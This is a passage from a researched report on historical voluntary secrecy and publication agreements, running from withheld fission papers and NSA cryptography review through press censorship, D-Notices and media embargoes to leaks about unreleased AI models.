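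Breit's plan resembled Szilard's, including its protection of credit for discoveries. But a national scientific body backed Breit, and he needed consent from only a few editors rather than every laboratory. Events in Europe had also changed people's minds. Germany was defeating France as he wrote his letters, and the French physicists who had refused in 1939 were no longer publishing. American physicists therefore had less reason to fear that a foreign competitor would take the credit for their work.

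The scientists seem to have kept to the arrangement. After researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium in December 1940, Glenn Seaborg's group submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*. The National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1998) likewise credits Breit's caution with keeping many important papers out of print until then.

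Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, says that self-censorship quickly gave way to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Newspapers, too, soon accepted a voluntary wartime code. A 2012 Physics Today article by Wellerstein quotes the physicist Gaylord Harnwell as saying that free nuclear research "ceased abruptly in 1941". The case of Breit's committee shows that scientists could keep a secret by agreement for a year or two in an emergency, but it offers little evidence about how long they would have done so in peacetime.

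### Did the missing graphite figure mislead Germany?

The most consequential result that American physicists withheld may have been Anderson and Fermi's finding, in the spring of 1940, that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions, but absorbs almost none of them. Carbon, in the form of graphite, seemed the only feasible choice to the Columbia group. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, changed his mind and asked Fermi to withhold it.

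Later that year, German physicists ran their own experiments and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs many neutrons. They switched to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart argues that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published. The agreement also kept Fermi's figure from America's future allies. French physicists had committed themselves to heavy water too, and after they escaped to Britain, their British colleagues followed their lead.

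Other historians doubt that the mistaken measurement made much difference. Mark Walker, who has studied the German project, points out that the physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced the problem to impurities in the graphite. On Walker's account, army officials still preferred heavy water because they thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. If so, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure something that at least one of them had already worked out.

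Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, blame the German project's failure mainly on poor strategic choices and poor organisation, though they also mention the strain of a war on two fronts and quarrels among the scientists. They work at the institute that grew out of the Soviet bomb project, so they have some reason to credit good management for success and blame bad management for failure. Still, a correct figure for carbon would not have supplied the resources or leadership that the German project lacked. The withheld measurement probably helped keep Germany on a slower route to a reactor, but it is much less certain that it kept Germany from building a bomb.

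American secrecy hid the measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, but Soviet physicists knew they needed it. In 1940 Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, reviewed ways to sustain a chain reaction and listed carbon as a possible moderator if it absorbed few enough neutrons. He could eventually measure the absorption himself.

### What Georgy Flerov inferred from the missing papers

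The same silence led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to conclude that the Americans had a secret nuclear project. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any neutron striking them. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941, when most physicists turned to war work. Flerov thought it urgent to restart it but could not convince his colleagues or government officials.

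Then he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that the work had become secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The physicist Rudolf Peierls told this story in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in his review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

Flerov had good grounds for his conclusion, because fission had been among the most exciting subjects in physics and so many Americans were unlikely to lose interest in it at once. In a passage that Ptak quotes from a book by Herbert York, another Soviet physicist, Igor Golovin, recalled that the lack of American response to Flerov's own discovery also helped to convince the Soviets that a bomb was under development. The lack of response was weaker evidence, because scientists ignore papers for many reasons.

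TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had publicly announced "voluntary censorship" of all the country's scientific publications, and that so little new research was free of secrecy that the *Physical Review* appeared once a month instead of twice. Flerov could work out from the journals that the Americans had something to hide, but not how to build a reactor or a bomb. The most important unpublished discoveries on Weart's list were that carbon would work as a moderator, that reactors could make plutonium, and that enough of uranium's rare fissionable form could be separated for a bomb.

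Flerov's letter probably changed less than the popular story suggests. Soviet spies had been sending reports on foreign bomb research since the autumn of 1941, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. They obtained the British government's Maud Report, which said that an atomic bomb was feasible, almost certainly through the civil servant John Cairncross. They also had information about the German project. In the autumn of 1942 the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, summarised such reports for Stalin. On 28 September, about five months after Flerov wrote, the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible.

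Peierls thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made any difference. Kovalchuk and colleagues say that Soviet leaders listened to several scientists whose views the intelligence supported. Beria feared that the British had planted false information in the spies' reports. Flerov's evidence, the disappearance of a whole subject from American journals, would have been much harder to fake. It is unknown whether anyone in Moscow weighed the evidence this way.

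The programme that followed was small, with about 100 people in Kurchatov's laboratory in 1944, including support staff. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, so at most Flerov helped to restart modest research somewhat earlier. His case matters more because he discovered that there was a secret just by noticing what American scientists had stopped publishing.

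### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1974, biologists instead paused some experiments while continuing to publish. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and cause disease, and asked for an international meeting to discuss the danger.

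About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that scientists should still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. The moratorium had lasted about seven months, and no violation came to light. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into rules for the researchers it funded. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau dates biologists' loss of freedom from government control to those rules.

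Nobody at Asilomar agreed to hide a result, although people often cite it as a precedent for withholding dangerous knowledge. Berg's letter publicly named the worrying experiments because he feared accidents, which other scientists could prevent only if they knew what to avoid. Naming the experiments would have been self-defeating if he had feared that an enemy might try them.

A pause on experiments also has a built-in check that a ban on papers lacks, because a biologist who broke the moratorium could not claim credit for the result without publishing it and so revealing the breach. Under Breit's rules, outsiders could not tell a physicist who had withheld a result from one who had never done the experiment.

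### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams of biologists were asked to withhold finished results. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made an altered flu virus, based on the H5N1 strain of bird flu, that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people in flu studies. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

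Fouchier had already described his findings at a scientific conference in Malta in September 2011, and journalists had reported on them. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board thus treated the result as public and tried to protect only the method. Its recommendation was not binding. The editors delayed the papers but wanted the government to set up a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

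The government did not have such a system ready in time. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. At the end of March the advisory board examined revised manuscripts and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clearer that ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The board also gave weight to the argument that health officials could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

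The request therefore delayed the details by about half a year but kept none of them secret permanently. It came too late to control who knew about the work, since reviewers had already read the papers and a conference audience had heard the main result. The lack of a trusted body to hold the sensitive details probably mattered just as much. Microsoft's protein researchers had such a body when they published in 2025.

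The arrangement was also partly compulsory. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad, and he applied under protest. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which they extended until January 2013. As in 1974, scientists found it easier to pause future work than to keep finished work out of print.

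### The review of cryptography papers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones, tried in the early 1980s to review academic papers with their authors' consent. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes several earlier clashes between the agency and university researchers. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its upcoming symposium might violate arms export law. The society held the symposium anyway, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own.

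In another case, the government used legal compulsion. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent. The Patent Office responded with a secrecy order that threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after public protests. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, that publishing the likely results of two proposed projects would seriously harm national security.

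The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then set up a nine-member group to look for a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

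Under the group's proposal, the NSA invited authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each paper with any requested changes and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore any request. Davida, the only member to oppose the plan, argued that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary system could be the first step to a compulsory one.

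By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found national-security problems in only two, and the agency and the authors resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein estimates that the field had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so participation appears to have been fairly high, though the NSA's total leaves out papers that authors never submitted. The field's small size helped because most of its members knew each other. The NSA also had the expertise to judge the papers, which no government agency would have in most other sciences. But only two papers were in dispute, so few authors had to decide whether to give up a publication at the agency's request.

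The NSA itself was not satisfied. It worried that a paper containing a major breakthrough might be published anyway, and that this would become more likely as businesses took an interest in encryption. The agency also received papers at the same time as journals did, so other people could read a paper before it objected. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and outside specialists at the same time.

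The arrangement gradually became less important as those worries came true. Companies needed encryption to protect electronic records and payments, and researchers outside the United States had no reason to ask the NSA for permission. In 1989 the agency objected when Xerox wanted to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a copy and distributed it over a computer network, which left little point in holding it back. In other cases the government used stronger measures. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that export rules restricted what academics could present at open meetings, and that review clauses in research contracts caused conflict between university and government cryptographers.

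### The agreements compared

The table covers only the period when each agreement was voluntary. It lists the two fission attempts separately because they had different members and opposite results.

| Agreement | Parties | Who stayed outside | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Physicists at Columbia and the Carnegie Institution, with supporters in Britain and Denmark | Joliot's team in Paris; the organisers did not invite Germany or the Soviet Union | Less than a month | Joliot's team published, and Columbia followed |
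| Breit's committee, from 1940 | Editors of American journals and leading American physicists | Soviet scientists; scientists in Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing because of the war | About one to two years | Formal wartime secrecy replaced it |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 (experiments only) | Berg and ten co-signatories, then biologists internationally | No known refusals | About seven months | The Asilomar conference replaced it with safety precautions |
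| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Two research teams, two journals and a US advisory board | People who already knew the results from the conference or from reviewing the papers | About half a year | The board reversed its advice, and both journals published in full |
| Cryptography review, from about 1981 | The NSA and authors who chose to submit papers | Davida opposed it; foreign researchers and authors who did not submit | Several years, with no clear end | It lost importance as the field grew and spread abroad |

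## When have journalists agreed not to publish, and did it work?

Breit kept American fission research out of print by persuading a few journal editors. Once the United States entered the war, the government needed the same restraint from thousands of newspaper, magazine and radio editors who competed for an audience, and they mostly complied for nearly four years. Later agreements among journalists have been much narrower, usually covering a single story, and some collapsed within weeks.

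### The Office of Censorship

The US government created the Office of Censorship in December 1941, less than two weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its director, Byron Price, had been executive news editor of the Associated Press. His staff had the legal power to open and stop mail and cables that crossed the border, but he had no legal power over the domestic press. "All we can do is request," he told reporters, according to a wartime news story reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*.

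In January 1942 the office issued its Code of Wartime Practices, with one edition for newspapers and magazines and another for broadcasters. It listed subjects that editors should leave out unless an appropriate official had released the information. These included troop and ship movements, the location of defences, details of war production, the president's travel plans and the weather, because a forecast could help enemy submarines and aircraft. Editors who were unsure could telephone the office at any hour for advice from former journalists.

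The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) addressed each station manager as "a voluntary censor" and invited managers to appeal to the office if anyone else made an unreasonable request. Price said many people wanted to keep things out of the papers for their own reasons, and he did not want a voluntary code to let anyone who walked into a newsroom suppress a story. When the War Department sent instructions to its press officers, he pointed out that these were not orders to newspapers.

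An editor who broke the press code faced a complaint from Price but no fine. However, the Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to disclose defence information in some circumstances, and the government could bar a publication from the mail. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known the make-up of the Japanese fleet before the Battle of Midway. A careful reader could have guessed from this that the Americans were reading Japanese codes. The Justice Department took the case to a grand jury, but the Navy would not explain to the jurors why the story was so damaging, because that would have revealed more about the codebreaking, and they refused to indict. At the time, the press code restricted news about American and Allied ships but not enemy ones, a gap that the office soon closed.

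Sweeney concludes in *Secrets of Victory*, a history of the office, that only one radio journalist, and nobody in print, deliberately broke the code once they knew of it and understood its purpose. Accidental breaches were more common. The record is remarkable, but conditions were unusually favourable. Most journalists wanted their country to win, and many had relatives in uniform. An editor who left out a ship's departure could expect competitors to do the same, and few of the omitted facts would have sold many newspapers.

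### The confidential note on atomic subjects

The atomic bomb was harder to keep secret, because the office could not ask editors to avoid the subject without telling them that it mattered. On 28 June 1943 Price sent them a confidential note asking them not to mention the production or use of "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting" or anything equivalent, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. The note also named uranium and other chemical elements, including several with no important part in the project, such as hafnium and rhenium, so that readers could not tell which one the government cared about.

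The note revealed a small part of the secret to protect the rest, since it told thousands of editors that the government was worried about atomic research. It also came too late to stop what magazines had already printed. In September 1940 the science reporter William Laurence had described the promise of uranium in the *Saturday Evening Post*, and officials later asked libraries to withdraw the issue.

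References to the project continued to appear. Patrick Washburn, a historian of journalism, documented many of them in his study of the office's work on the bomb. In March 1944, John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, described a closed town in New Mexico, named Robert Oppenheimer as its head and passed on rumours about the weapons being developed there. That August, Arthur Hale, a commentator on the Mutual radio network, talked about atomic research and a secret plant in Washington State. A science-fiction magazine also printed a story about a uranium bomb.

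None of these breaches led to general coverage. When an item slipped through, the office asked other outlets not to repeat it, and most complied because editors trusted it to ask the same of all their competitors. A single column of rumours looked like gossip, but follow-up stories in a dozen newspapers would have confirmed them.

It is hard to judge how much the silence achieved. There is no good evidence that Germany learned of the project from American newspapers, but Germany might also have missed or disbelieved a clearer report. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project and did not need the press. The agreement did keep the bomb from the American public until the government announced it on 6 August 1945. TIME reported that when the office closed later that month, only the facts about how to make the bomb stayed on the secret list, and the Army took over protecting them.

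The wartime cooperation between Price's censors and the press did not carry over to later conflicts, according to the reference publisher EBSCO (2023).

### The Japanese balloon bombs

The office's handling of Japanese balloon bombs shows that the same silence can mislead an enemy and endanger the public. Between November 1944 and April 1945, Japan released about 9,300 hydrogen balloons into the high-altitude winds that cross the Pacific. They carried incendiary and explosive bombs meant to start forest fires and cause panic in North America. People found or saw only about 300 there.

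After a few early news reports, the office asked editors in January 1945 to print nothing more about the balloons. Japanese officers could not observe where the balloons landed, so they depended on foreign news for evidence that the weapon worked. They learned of very few landings, including one that a Chinese newspaper had reported. Japan stopped the launches in April.

The silence probably contributed to that decision, since the officers in charge had little success to show for a costly programme. But American bombing had also disrupted the hydrogen supply, and the winds that carried the balloons weaken in spring. The balloons were also doing little damage, partly because the winter forests were too wet to burn well. The most striking hit came in March, when a balloon happened to hit a power line and briefly halted plutonium production for the atomic bomb at Hanford, in Washington State.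 Accurate news coverage might have encouraged Japan to adjust the design, or it might have shown that the project was failing.

The harm done by silence is clearer. On 5 May 1945 Elsie Mitchell, a minister's pregnant wife, and five children from his Sunday school were on a picnic near Bly, Oregon, when they found a Japanese balloon bomb, which exploded and killed all six. They were the only people killed by enemy action on the American mainland during the war, and nobody had warned the public that such objects might be dangerous. Japan had already stopped launching the balloons, although American officials did not know it.

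On 22 May the War and Navy departments publicly described the balloons and told people not to touch them, while the press continued to leave out where particular ones had landed. The government could have done this in January, because picnickers needed only to know what a balloon looked like, not the places and dates that Japan most needed. The warning would have confirmed to Japan that some balloons had arrived, but Japan had already read that in the Chinese report.

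### Britain's D-Notices

Britain has run a voluntary press system for more than a century, in peace and war. The government and newspapers set up the first committee in 1912 to issue requests known as D-Notices. These became Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) notices in 2015, after two name changes that Allison describes in *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom*.

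A senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the DSMA Committee. Its *How the system works* lists four more seats for government departments and 17 for people nominated by media organisations, including the BBC, ITN, Sky, the Press Association, and the trade bodies for newspapers and books. The media members choose the vice-chair. The secretary is a civil servant paid from the ministry's budget, but he serves both the government and the media, and the vice-chair helps select him. He or one of two deputies is always on duty to advise journalists.

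The committee's five standing notices cover military operations, weapons, special forces and intelligence work, sensitive sites, and the personal details of people in sensitive jobs. An editor with a story on one of these subjects is supposed to ask the secretary for advice before publishing, but may reject all or part of it. If a department is worried about a particular story, the secretary can send every editor a confidential letter about it. Officials cannot issue a new notice without the media members' consent, and no notice applies to information already widely available.

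The DSMA Committee says in *What powers do the DSMA-Notice Secretary/Committee have?* that it and its secretary have no powers "except those of argument and persuasion." If an editor publishes something damaging by mistake, the secretary may call to suggest how to limit the harm. If the editor did it on purpose, the secretary takes no further action. The committee's *If an editor does publish/broadcast something which is damaging to national security* adds that a government department may still go to the police or the courts, but without the committee's involvement. A British editor who ignores a notice therefore faces no penalty from the committee but can still be prosecuted under secrecy law for the same article.

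Journalists do not use the system much. In the six months to 17 April 2026, the secretariat received 52 requests for advice: 19 from the media, 17 from officials and 16 from members of the public (DSMA Committee, 2026). The ten-year average for a six-month period is 65. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) record that media members at the April meeting said they were surprised that the number was so low. The count alone does not show whether this is because journalists understand the rules well, seldom have such stories or publish without asking.

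Two cases from that meeting show when advice helps. A defence editor planned to report that American special forces aircraft had landed at an air base in Gloucestershire and that British special forces had taken part in the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The secretariat did not object to his reporting the landing but advised him not to speculate about British involvement. In the other case, a government department feared that a documentary about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings would show classified decontamination methods. The department considered the matter too sensitive to explain even to the secretary, so he could not advise the producers. The footage turned out to have been on the internet for more than eight years, and Channel 4 broadcast the film.

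The DSMA Committee regards some of its interventions as successful. In 2024 it sent editors a confidential letter to protect small numbers of people deployed around Lebanon, and nobody repeated the story that had caused concern, according to its *DSMA Autumn 2024 Minutes* (2024). But the story had already appeared once, and editors may not have wanted to repeat it anyway.

### Do any of the notices cover AI?

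None of the summaries in the DSMA Committee's *Standing notices* mentions AI. The first notice covers "cyber activity, technology, methods and techniques" that support Britain's defence, wording already used in the committee's *DSMA Notices* (2021). It would probably cover an AI tool that British forces or spies used, but not a company's discovery about its own commercial model, unless the discovery also revealed something about British operations.

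The committee's recent work has also barely touched on the subject. Journalists and officials asked for no advice on cyber matters in the six months to April 2026, compared with nine requests in the period the committee reviewed in autumn 2024. The secretary attended an event on editorial standards and AI held by IPSO, a press regulator, but it was about how journalists use AI. The DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA-Notice Review?* explains that an independent review in 2015 recommended bringing digital media into the system. The review kept the system's purpose tied to military and intelligence secrets, people's safety, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

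That last purpose gives the committee some room to cover AI findings. A report explaining how a model like Mythos Preview breaks into a power company's software might well lead to such an attack. The committee can also add subjects, and it recently added counter-terrorism policing, according to its *DSMA Spring 2025 Minutes* (2025). But a notice on dangerous AI findings would need the consent of the media members and would not apply to editors abroad, where most frontier developers and many of the journalists who cover them work.

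### The disputes of 1967 and 2013

The D-Notice system depends on editors trusting the government to use it only for security. In February 1967 Chapman Pincher reported in the *Daily Express* that the security authorities regularly examined thousands of private cables and telegrams leaving Britain. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, accused the newspaper of breaching two D-Notices, although the notices were only advisory. He appointed an inquiry of senior politicians and a judge, which found that the newspaper had not breached them, but his government refused to accept its conclusion about the article. The press was furious, and the committee's secretary, Leslie Lohan, resigned.

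In June 2013 *The Guardian* began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had taken from the agency. It did not consult the committee before its first stories, partly because its editor, Alan Rusbridger, feared officials would use the warning to seek a court order. The committee's secretary sent editors a confidential letter on 7 June asking them to take care with further details, and a political blog soon published it. *The Guardian* kept publishing but began asking the secretary's advice on later articles.

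Officials then threatened legal action. In July, *Guardian* staff destroyed the computers that held the files in London while two government technicians watched. Neither the voluntary system nor this later pressure stopped the stories. Other copies of the files were abroad, and the newspaper kept reporting from New York, where an injunction would have been much harder for the government to get.

### Four agreements since 1975

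Without a standing system, editors have to decide whether to publish each story individually. Four well-documented cases differ greatly in how many outlets took part and how long they waited.

In 1974 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used a ship called the *Glomar Explorer* to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor. The ship's supposed owner, the billionaire Howard Hughes, had claimed it would mine the seabed. On 7 February 1975 the *Los Angeles Times* published an incomplete and partly mistaken account. The CIA's director, William Colby, then called editors and persuaded about ten news organisations to hold the story so that the agency could return for the rest of the submarine. Jack Anderson, a syndicated columnist, refused. He thought the project wasted public money and revealed it on the radio on 18 March. The agency abandoned its plan to return. When a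 journalist later requested the records of Colby's campaign, the agency said it could neither confirm nor deny that they existed, an answer that American lawyers still call a Glomar response.

The second case involved only *The New York Times*. By the autumn of 2004, its reporters James Risen and Eric Lichtblau had found that the National Security Agency was listening to some Americans' international calls without warrants. Officials told the editors that publication would alert terrorists, and the paper held the article for more than a year, past the presidential election. It published the article on 16 December 2005. By then Risen had put the finding in a book due out within weeks, so the editors had to either print the story or let their own reporter reveal it elsewhere.

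In December 2007 British news organisations agreed with the Ministry of Defence not to report that Prince Harry was going to Afghanistan with the army. The ministry had cancelled an earlier posting to Iraq after publicity made him a target. In return, it gave the media interviews and film to use when he came home. An Australian magazine, *New Idea*, reported the deployment in January, but hardly anyone noticed. The magazine later said it had not known of any agreement. On 28 February 2008 the Drudge Report, a widely read American website, published the news. British outlets followed within hours, and the army brought the prince home early.

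The Taliban kidnapped David Rohde, a *New York Times* reporter, near Kabul on 10 November 2008. His editors feared that publicity would raise his value as a hostage and asked other organisations to stay silent. About 40 agreed. Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, arranged for its administrators to remove mentions of the kidnapping that users kept adding. A few outlets, including an Afghan news agency, published the news, but the larger ones did not follow. Rohde escaped in June 2009, and the *Times* then reported the kidnapping.

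| Case | Outlets that held the story | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glomar Explorer*, 1975 | About ten | Less than six weeks | Anderson revealed it, and the others published within a day or so |
| Warrantless wiretapping, 2004–05 | One | More than a year | The *Times* published shortly before its reporter's book |
| Prince Harry, 2007–08 | Most of the British media and some foreign outlets | About ten weeks | The Drudge Report published, and the army withdrew him |
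| David Rohde, 2008–09 | About 40 | Seven months | Rohde escaped |

### Why one defection releases the rest

A larger agreement is more likely to fail. If each outlet had a 2% chance of publishing, independently of the others, the secret would hold 98% of the time with one outlet, about 82% with ten, and about 45% with 40. Real editors do not decide independently, but the arithmetic explains why organisers worry most about whoever has not joined.

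Editors who withhold a fact to keep it from an adversary lose their reason to wait once a prominent outlet publishes it, because the adversary can now read it there. Further silence would only keep the fact from their own readers. The first outlet to publish also gets most of the credit, so editors who suspect that a competitor is about to break the agreement are tempted to publish first.

The agreement can even make the eventual disclosure more damaging, because outlets that hold a story usually keep working on it so that they are ready when it breaks. Anderson's broadcast was short, but *The New York Times* had a detailed account by its reporter Seymour Hersh and printed it the next day. British broadcasters had hours of interviews and film of Prince Harry, which they used as soon as the Drudge Report published the story.

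A breach may not end an agreement if few people notice it. The British agreement continued after *New Idea* published, seven weeks before Drudge, and the one about Rohde continued after reports of the kidnapping appeared in Afghanistan. In both cases, editors apparently judged that the important audience had not yet heard the news.

Rohde's case also shows that 40 outlets can keep a secret for months when their interests coincide. Every organisation with reporters in a war zone knew it might need the same favour, and the story contained little that the public urgently needed to know. Anderson had no such stake in the *Glomar* secret, and he thought the public had a right to hear how the agency spent its money. The number of participants seems to matter less than whether each would want the agreement without being asked.

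### Why American courts rarely stop publication

If an American official cannot persuade an editor to withhold a story, a judge is unlikely to block it before publication. The leading case began on 13 June 1971, when *The New York Times* started publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of decisions about the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, had copied it and given it to the newspaper. After three instalments, the government obtained a temporary court order halting the series.

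Ellsberg then gave copies to *The Washington Post*. When the government sued that paper too, he gave parts to *The Boston Globe* and others, so new extracts kept appearing during the litigation. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying prior restraint.

All nine justices wrote opinions, and they did not settle on one test. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court had suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Embarrassment or possible later harm would not come close to meeting either standard.

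A news report that an AI model has a dangerous capability would almost certainly fall short too, because the harm would depend on what somebody else did next. Working instructions for a weapon are a closer case, and in 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

The ruling leaves two legal risks for journalists. Several justices said the government might prosecute a newspaper after publication even if it could not block publication beforehand. Journalists can also be liable for breaking a promise. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect two Minnesota newspapers from paying damages to a source they had named after promising not to. A company might try the same argument against a reporter who broke an embargo, though it is much more likely to stop inviting that reporter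 to briefings.

### What AI reporters do now

AI reporters routinely accept embargoes on product news. In 2019, OpenAI briefed reporters on GPT-2 early enough for them to publish on the day of the announcement, and some researchers complained that journalists had learned of the work before they did. These embargoes usually last only a few days, so they are weak evidence of whether reporters would give up a story permanently.

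Journalists who cover computer security also leave out details that would help an attacker, at least until the software's maker has issued a fix. They lose little by doing so, because readers want to know that a flaw exists, how serious it is and whether to update their software, and very few need the code that exploits it. Most reporters had no such choice with the flaws that Mythos Preview found, because Anthropic had not given them the details.

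Even this custom can fail when a journalist is outside the arrangement. In 2017 researchers discovered Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws in most modern processors that could expose passwords and other private data. Chip makers and software companies prepared fixes for months and planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. On 2 January *The Register*, a technology news site, reported that programmers were urgently rewriting part of the Linux operating system to deal with a fault in Intel's chips. The companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

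There is no publicly known case of news organisations agreeing to withhold an AI capability finding, or of a single outlet holding such a story at the request of a company or government. Recent reporting suggests that journalists are willing to publish. According to Yeni Şafak, Axios used more than two dozen sources for its November 2026 article on models that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI consider too powerful to release.

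One reason is that the news is the capability's existence and level. Editors can omit the method, as security reporters do, but they have no article if they can't say the capability exists. Another is that developers themselves usually announce their most alarming results. Price could tell editors that the government was not seeking publicity for the atomic bomb, whereas AI companies have products to sell. Altman had called Anthropic's warnings a sales technique, and Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raises another possibility, that talk of danger hides a shortage of the computing power needed to serve the public. A reporter with those suspicions would want strong evidence before agreeing to keep quiet for a company's sake.

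Secret agreements are hard to find while they last. The public learned about Rohde's kidnapping only after his escape, and about the long delay to the wiretapping story only when *The New York Times* admitted it in print. People in the AI industry talk freely to reporters, so a pact covering dozens of those reporters would probably have come to light by now, but one editor holding back one story would be much harder to detect.

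## How much do confidential leaks reveal?

Leaks from AI companies often reveal that a capability exists and roughly how strong it is before the developer means to announce it. They less often reveal, at least to the public, how the developer built it. Some leaks come from insiders who decide to tell a reporter, some from casual conversation, and some from files that a company exposes by mistake.

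### What insiders tell reporters

An early leak came in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. It also reported that some staff saw promise in a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), because a model given a lot of computing power could solve mathematics problems at a grade-school level. Reuters had not seen the letter. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he called the report an "unfortunate leak", which all but confirmed that the project existed.

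In July 2024 Reuters described an internal OpenAI document about a project called Strawberry, formerly Q*. The company hoped to improve a model's reasoning after its main training, and eventually to have it plan ahead and carry out "deep research" on the internet by itself. One source compared the work to a method Stanford researchers published in 2022, in which a model writes out its reasoning and trains on the attempts that reached the right answer.

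OpenAI released the result, a model called o1, that September. It worked through a problem in steps before answering, and OpenAI said it scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. A product named deep research followed in February 2025.

The leaks had therefore correctly revealed the project's existence and general direction about ten months before o1 appeared. They gave only a hint of the method, and success at grade-school mathematics did not show how far the approach would go. The most dramatic claim is the most doubtful. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter, and a law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI found that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused it.

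Some leaks give outsiders very little advance notice. On Wednesday 24 June 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that only a small group of partners would get GPT-5.6 at first, and two people familiar with the matter told The Information. On Thursday, Axios repeated the news and reported a memo in which Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI announced the limited preview on Friday. The leak accurately described the release plan but revealed nothing about how the model worked.

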